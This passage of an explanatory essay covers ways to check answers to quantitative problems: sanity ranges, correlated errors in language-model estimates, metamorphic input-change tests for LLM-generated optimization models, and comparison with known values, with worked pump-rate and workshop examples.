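General knowledge is enough to check the university problem. Universities have more students than professors, so an answer of 50 students for 300 professors looks absurd. Nobody has a similar expectation about cheesecake and strudel. The numbers in a problem can also limit the answer. Ahito, for example, can't have run more than the 52 miles that all three people ran together.

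Published limits and past results are harder to find but don't depend on the solver's reading. Yuan and Ramanathan based their ranges on physics and checked them against the repository's data. They had also refined some of the system's rules using papers from the test, so the ranges may fit those papers better than new ones. A correct new result could also fall outside a range drawn from old results. A person therefore makes the final check in their system, viewing the new curve in red against all the existing ones in grey.

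Asking a model for the range is easier, but models often make it too narrow. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked several models for rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, as ranges that should contain the answer 99% of the time. On average, the ranges contained the right answer only 65% of the time, so using them as sanity bounds would have meant rejecting about a third of the right answers.

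Asking for more certainty hardly helped. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when asked for 90% certainty, and 64% when asked for 99%. Epstein and colleagues then used questions with known answers to measure how far the answers fell outside the ranges, and widened later ranges accordingly. This brought coverage close to 99%, but wider ranges catch fewer errors, and the correction is reliable only if new questions resemble those used to set it. The models tested were small ones from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may estimate their uncertainty better.

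#### The same model for the answer and the range

A model that supplies both an answer and the range used to check it can make the same mistake in both. If it wrongly uses 154 kg as the patient's weight, it will also base the range of pump rates on that weight, and 28.9 mL an hour will fall within the range.

Errors in the size of an estimate largely persist when a model answers the same question repeatedly. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 estimation questions and measured the errors in powers of ten. For the typical model, 91% of the variation in error came from error shared by all of the model's answers to a question. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by only 1.7%.

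The spread of a model's own answers is therefore a poor basis for a sanity bound. In groups of five answers, the middle half typically spanned a factor of about 1.6, but single answers were wrong by more than two powers of ten on average. Letting copies of a model see one another's answers made them agree much more closely but hardly reduced the error.

A different model would be a better source for the range, but its errors would not be independent of the first model's. The correlation between errors was 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for answers from different models. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, so their errors were often in the same direction. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and answered without a separate reasoning phase, and the questions depended on facts they may not have known. Errors could follow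 a different pattern in a dose calculation, where the text supplies the numbers.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also had the models list the factors of an estimate and a program multiply them. The results got worse, with the share of answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 rising from 51.5% to 66.9%. The researchers' explanation is that several wrong factors can multiply into an enormous error, while a single overall guess stays closer to a familiar size.

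## Changing the inputs and watching the answer

The doctor's order implies how the pump rate must change when another quantity changes, even though it doesn't state the rate itself. The pump would have to run half as fast if the bag held twice as much of the drug, and twice as fast if the patient weighed twice as much. In an input-change test, the checker changes one of the given quantities, recomputes the answer from the same set-up, and sees whether the answer changes as the problem requires.

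| What the nurse does | Rate (mL/h) | Twice the drug | Twice the weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets it up correctly | 13.1 | 6.5 | 26.2 | Passes |
| Multiplies by the concentration | 33.5 | 67.1 | 67.1 | Fails |
| Leaves out the weight | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.19 | Fails |
| Reads 800 mg for 400 mg | 6.5 | 3.3 | 13.1 | Passes |
| Takes 154 lb as 154 kg | 28.9 | 14.4 | 57.8 | Passes |

Doubling the amount of drug shows that the equation is wrong, because the calculated rate rises when it should fall. The rate stays at 0.19 when the weight is doubled, which shows that the calculation leaves out weight.

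The misread-bag and pounds errors pass both tests because each makes the rate wrong by a constant factor. Let f(x) be the right answer for inputs x, and suppose the nurse always gets k × f(x). Changing the inputs from x to x′ multiplies the right answer by f(x′) ÷ f(x). It multiplies the nurse's answer by (k × f(x′)) ÷ (k × f(x)), which is the same number. The contact-lens error would also pass, since the price of one lens is always half the price of a pair.

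A test can also miss a wrong equation if it changes the wrong quantity. In the university problem, doubling the professors from 300 to 600 doubles the number of students under both the correct equation, S = 6P, and the wrong one, 6S = P. Keeping 300 professors but changing "six times as many" to "twelve times as many" reveals the error, because the number of students should double to 3,600 but the wrong equation halves it from 50 to 25.

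Rewording the order can expose a failure to convert pounds to kilograms. If someone replaces 154 lb with 69.9 kg and the nurse starts again from the order, the rate should stay the same, but a nurse who ignores the unit will get 28.9 the first time and 13.1 the second. This tests how the nurse reads the order as well as the calculation, but it can produce many false alarms, as in Atta-Duncan's comparison of reworded problems.

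### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers call this method metamorphic testing and use it when they have no practical way to tell whether a program's output is right, a difficulty known as the oracle problem. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) gave the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. Confirming that no shorter route exists is hard in a large network. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest route back must be the same length. In their example, running a faulty program on the return journey and on two parts of the route reveals the fault.

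A metamorphic relation is a rule that connects several inputs with their outputs. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Replacing a word with a synonym should leave the label unchanged. The tester never checks whether either label is correct, so two wrong labels pass if they match.

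A relation can be true but too weak to expose a wrong formula. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) describes tax software that charges a flat 12%. On an income of $20,000 it gives $2,400 instead of $2,168, because the first $11,600 should be taxed at only 10%. It still passes a test that a higher income must not lead to lower tax. The paper therefore uses relations among more than two inputs. Under the correct formula, the first $10,000 of income adds $1,000 of tax and the next $10,000 adds $1,168. The flat rate adds $1,200 both times, so comparing the two increases would expose the error.

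The tester also has to choose changes that have the intended effect. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models and warns that a paraphrase or misspelling can alter the meaning of a text. The answer may then change for a good reason, and the test raises a false alarm.

### Testing an optimization model

Changing a number is safer than changing a sentence, provided the tester knows what the number stands for. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) develops input-change tests for business optimization models, the kind that Opt-Verifier checks by restating them. Li and Hai give each number in the problem a role: a capacity, a requirement, a cost, a reward, a rate (such as the hours needed for one item) or a ratio (a share of a total). A model is faithful if it uses every number only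 in its role. They then use established results in optimization theory to work out how any faithful model must respond when a number changes.

Suppose a workshop makes chairs and tables. A chair earns $20 and takes 1 hour and 3 boards. A table earns $30 and takes 2 hours and 2 boards. The workshop has 40 hours and 60 boards. If it makes c chairs and t tables, it has to maximise

20c + 30t, where c + 2t ≤ 40 and 3c + 2t ≤ 60.

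The best plan is 10 chairs and 15 tables, which earns $650.

**Direction.** Extra hours can't lower the best profit, because every plan that was possible before remains possible. With 80 hours, the profit rises to $900. If the modeller had reversed the limit on hours and written c + 2t ≥ 40, the model would have no solution when the 40 is raised to 80, because the boards run out after 60 hours of work. Extra capacity would have made the result worse, so the model must be wrong. The modeller can also check for diminishing returns. Going from 40 to 60 hours adds $250, so the next 20 hours can't add more than that, and they add nothing.

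**Limits.** Raising the hours needed to make a product to an impossible level should have the same effect as banning it. If each table took a million hours, the workshop would make 20 chairs and no tables, and earn $400. But if the modeller had swapped the hours for tables and chairs, the million hours would apply to chairs, and the model's answer would be 30 tables and $900.

Another limit test sets a capacity to zero. If a customer has ordered four chairs, no plan can fill the order with zero hours, so a model that still produces a plan is missing the limit on hours. Li and Hai rely on a reference formulation, which lists the correct constraints, to know in advance that the problem should become impossible.

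If a delivery company pays only for what it delivers, setting its deliveries to zero must bring its lowest cost to zero. Any other result shows an error, such as an invented fixed charge.

**Exchange.** Swapping all the chair's numbers with all the table's only changes the products' names, so the profit must stay at $650. If the model mistakenly multiplies the table's profit by ten, the calculated profit changes from $6,000 before the swap to $4,000 after it, which reveals the error.

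Li and Hai prove that these tests are sound, meaning that every faithful model passes them. A failure therefore proves that the model doesn't use the numbers in their stated roles, and it shows which number and rule are involved. An unfaithful model may also pass, so passing doesn't prove that a model is faithful.

### Why a threshold causes false alarms

For the pump, a change in weight must change the rate, but a correct optimization model may give the same answer after a limit changes, because the best plan may be far from that limit.

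This is a problem for the earlier tester in *ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which makes extreme changes, such as cutting a capacity to a thousandth of its value or multiplying demand by 100, and measures how much the model's optimal value changes. If the optimal value changes by less than 5%, the tester reports that the constraint is probably missing, and a language model tries to repair it. If it changes by between 5% and 30%, the tester records the result as uncertain and leaves the model unchanged.

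Suppose the workshop can store up to 30,000 items. Dividing this limit by 1,000 leaves room for 30, but the best plan makes only 25, so the profit doesn't change. The tester then reports the storage limit as missing, although the model includes it. Cutting a limit to zero wouldn't always help, because the limit might apply to a product that the best plan doesn't make.

Li and Hai prove that no threshold solves this. In the storage example, the change is exactly zero, so any threshold above zero flags the correct model. A threshold of zero flags nothing, because no change can be smaller than zero.

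Lian and colleagues anticipated false alarms. They kept the threshold low and cancelled any repair that changed the result by more than 4%. A tester that often raises false alarms can still be useful if a bad repair is easy to undo. Their full system, which also makes the language model plan its formulation before coding it, raised the share of correct answers from 22.6% to 31.1% with the strongest model they tested.

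### What the tests caught

To measure the catch rate, Li and Hai planted 6,947 single errors in copies of 326 correct models of word problems from NL4Opt. They ran their tests with and without a reference formulation, and ran their own version of the threshold tester on the same models.

| Planted error | Caught with a reference | Caught without one | Flagged by threshold tester | Most productive test |
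|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% | Direction |
| Constraint left out | 42.9% | 0.0% | 86.8% | Limits |
| Two limits swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% | 62.9% | Limits |
| Cost or profit left out | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% | Exchange |
| Maximises instead of minimising, or the reverse | 100.0% | 100.0% | 56.4% | Comparison with the stated goal |
| Two items' rates swapped | 27.1% | 26.8% | 78.5% | Limits |
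| Limit fixed at its original value | 60.8% | 37.5% | 91.3% | Zero requirements |
| Rate, cost or profit fixed at its original value | 38.8% | 38.8% | 94.8% | Exchange |
| One quantity multiplied by 10 | 38.8% | 38.5% | 78.4% | Exchange |
| Whole objective doubled | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% | None |
| Redundant constraint added | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% | None |
| No error | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% | |

The threshold tester flagged more of the faulty models, but it also flagged 54.9% of the correct ones. Li and Hai's tests flagged no correct models, as expected from the proofs. With a reference, the tests caught 56.1% of the errors in the first five rows, which Li and Hai call core errors.

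A failure is therefore strong evidence of an error, but a pass is only weak evidence that the model is correct. Correct models pass the sound tests about 2.3 times as often as models with core errors when a reference is available, but only about 1.4 times as often without one. The ratio for the threshold tester is about 1.7, so a pass from it is slightly stronger evidence than a pass from the sound tests without a reference.

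How many errors these tests catch depends heavily on whether the theory guarantees a result in the particular case. Li and Hai's tests caught all 270 omitted constraints for which the reference confirmed that the problem should become impossible. Without a reference, they caught none of them, because a deleted constraint leaves nothing in the model to test. The overall catch rate fell from 44.5% to 29.2%.

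The tests also caught some faulty models that happened to give the right answer. Across the error types in the first eight rows, 1,321 faulty models had the correct optimal value, so comparing them with an answer key would not have revealed the errors. This can happen when a model leaves out a limit that doesn't affect the best plan. The input-change tests caught 534 of the 1,321 (40.4%), because changing the numbers made the error affect the answer.

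In a smaller comparison with 132 faulty and 60 correct optimization models, a language model found many more errors than Li and Hai's tests. DeepSeek-V4-flash read each problem and its model five times and gave a majority verdict. It caught 93.2% of the errors and wrongly rejected 11.7% of the correct models, so a correct model was about 13 times as likely to pass as a faulty one. Li and Hai's tests caught 47.7% of the errors and rejected no correct models. Excluding doubled objectives and redundant constraints, the tests caught only one error that DeepSeek missed. Their main advantages are that a failure proves there is an error and shows where to look, and that an audit takes only about 0.014 seconds.

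### Errors that no change reveals

Li and Hai also prove which errors their tests can't find. A model that multiplies one quantity by a constant factor passes every test that changes a single quantity, provided the tester has no reference. The profit still rises when it should, zero is still zero, and an enormous number is still enormous. The pounds in the pump calculation went undetected for the same reason.

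Only an exchange test can expose such an error without a reference, and it needs two items with the same kinds of numbers. It could detect the tenfold profit on tables because chairs also have a profit. It would miss a wrong factor on the 40 hours because both products share that limit. It cannot be used on the pump calculation, which has only one bag.

The exchange test can miss a misread number even when the two items match. Suppose the reader records the profit on a table as $300 instead of $30 before anyone builds the model. The swap moves the wrong $300 to the chair with the table's other data, so the result is $6,000 both times. The test does catch a tenfold error inside the model, because that factor stays with the table. Li and Hai's system also checks that each recorded number appears in the text, which would catch the 300 unless 300 appears there for another reason.

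Doubling the whole objective also goes undetected. Li and Hai call this harmless because the best plan stays the same. That is true for someone who only needs to know how many chairs and tables to make, but anyone who needs the profit will be told $1,300 instead of $650.

A redundant constraint goes undetected if it has no effect at any of the values tested. If the modeller invents a limit of 1,000 chairs, no test will reveal it unless it gives the workshop enough hours and boards to make more than that.

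### Misreading a number's role

The guarantee holds only if the tester assigns each number the right role. In normal use, the tester is a language model that reads the problem and assigns the roles. Suppose it mistakes the 3 boards needed for a chair for a capacity. The tests then check whether raising that number increases the profit. In the correct model, raising it from 3 to 4 lowers the profit from $650 to about $633, so the correct model fails.

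Mistakes like this were common when Qwen2.5-7B both assigned the roles and wrote the optimization models. Li and Hai's tests flagged 155 of its 562 optimization models that had given the right answer on NL4Opt. A language model reviewed every case, and people checked some of its findings. In 119 cases (76.8%), the optimization model matched the text but the assigned roles were wrong. Another 31 optimization models contained an error other than the one reported, and in 5 the reported error was real.

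Li and Hai reduced the false alarms by skipping a test when the model used a number in a way that contradicted the number's assigned role. This cut the flags from 155 to 13. But it also cut the share of wrong models that the tests caught from 27.6% to 15.9%, because a contradiction can mean that the model is wrong and the role is right.

A misreading doesn't cause a contradiction if Qwen repeats it in both steps. If Qwen reads "at most 40 hours" as a minimum when it assigns the roles and again when it writes the model, the tests check for the wrong behaviour and the model passes them.

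### Asking about simplified cases

A language model can also judge whether the result of a changed input makes sense. *VERISIMPL* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to turn an optimization model into small, concrete questions. For each constraint, the solver finds a plan that meets it with room to spare, one that only just meets it, and one that breaks it. A language model reads the original problem and decides whether each plan is allowed. If the constraint is right, the language model should allow the first two plans and reject the third.

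In one example, a timber company can store 200,000 units, but the faulty model divides this by 10,000 and allows only 20. The solver generates plans with 19, 20 and 21 units in storage. The language model can determine from the text that all three are allowed, but the faulty model excludes the plan with 21. This difference reveals the constant-factor error, which tests that only change the storage capacity would miss.

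The system also hides parts of the best plan and asks the language model to fill them in. For instance, it gives the purchases, sales and stock and asks for the profit. Abdul Rahman and colleagues generated up to ten models for each problem and chose the one that passed most of these checks. Asking for one model directly gave an average accuracy across four sets of problems of 56.6% with GPT-4o and 62.5% with DeepSeek-R1. Running each model and fixing its coding errors alone raised these averages to 59.1% and 67.9%, and the full method raised them to 65.5% and 72.8%.

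When a GPT-4o model passed every check, it was right 91.5% of the time on average. On NL4Opt, 92.7% of the models that passed were right, but 88.1% of all the chosen models there were right, whether or not they passed. The published percentages imply that 76 of 237 right models and 6 of 32 wrong ones passed every check, so right models were only 1.7 times as likely to pass as wrong ones (the likelihood ratio). On the harder industrial problems, 10 of 44 right models and 2 of 52 wrong ones passed, a ratio of about 6. Both ratios are rough because few wrong models passed.

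The wrong models that pass tend to involve a shared misreading. In one problem, a company makes two dog foods and wants to maximise its profit. The faulty model subtracted the cost of processing but left out the cost of the grain and meat. On one attempt, the language model calculated the profit correctly, and the faulty model failed the check. On another, the language model omitted the same costs, and the faulty model passed. An input-change test could have helped, because raising the price of grain must lower the profit from any plan that uses grain, but the faulty model's profit would have stayed the same.

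### Checking against a known answer

Checking against one known answer can expose a wrong constant factor, which doubling the inputs never reveals. Suppose a ward's printed table lists 13.1 mL an hour for a 70 kg patient on this dose and bag. A nurse who thinks a milligram is 100 micrograms will get 131 for the same patient and see that it conflicts with the table. In the lawn problem, Sara must earn nothing for four mowings, but the formula 4x gives $16. A known answer won't reveal a misread label, though. The nurse who read 800 mg would use the table's 400 mg when checking the table's patient, and would get the listed 13.1.

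In *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics*, Padhi (2026) describes relying on such checks for research mathematics. His mathematical training was a single university course in multivariable calculus. Claude supplied the ideas, proofs and code, while he chose the problems, ran the computations and looked for errors. His main rule was to compare each derivation with a value known from elsewhere, as early and with as little effort as possible. He did not count agreement between two constructions as evidence if they shared the same assumptions.

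In one case, Claude built a chain of five steps and checked each against the one before. If the first step had been wrong, the later checks could still have passed, because each assumed the previous step was correct. Padhi then ran a twenty-line script that compared the result of the whole chain with seven exact values, two of which had not been used to build it, and all seven matched.

Padhi also tried every new tool on a solved problem before using it on an open one. This revealed that a routine in a mathematical software library failed on the library's own examples, and it uncovered a sign error that had spoiled two days of work. He reports that comparison with known values caught every error he lists, and that inspection caught none. His list can't include errors that both methods missed.

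Checking a calculation against several known answers may still miss an error. A bug in one program corrupted a sequence of numbers only after about the 104th term, so checking the early terms didn't reveal it. In work on the game of Chomp, the formula 2b − 3 gave the right value for every whole number b from 2 to 6, but for b = 7 it gives 11 and the correct value is 12.
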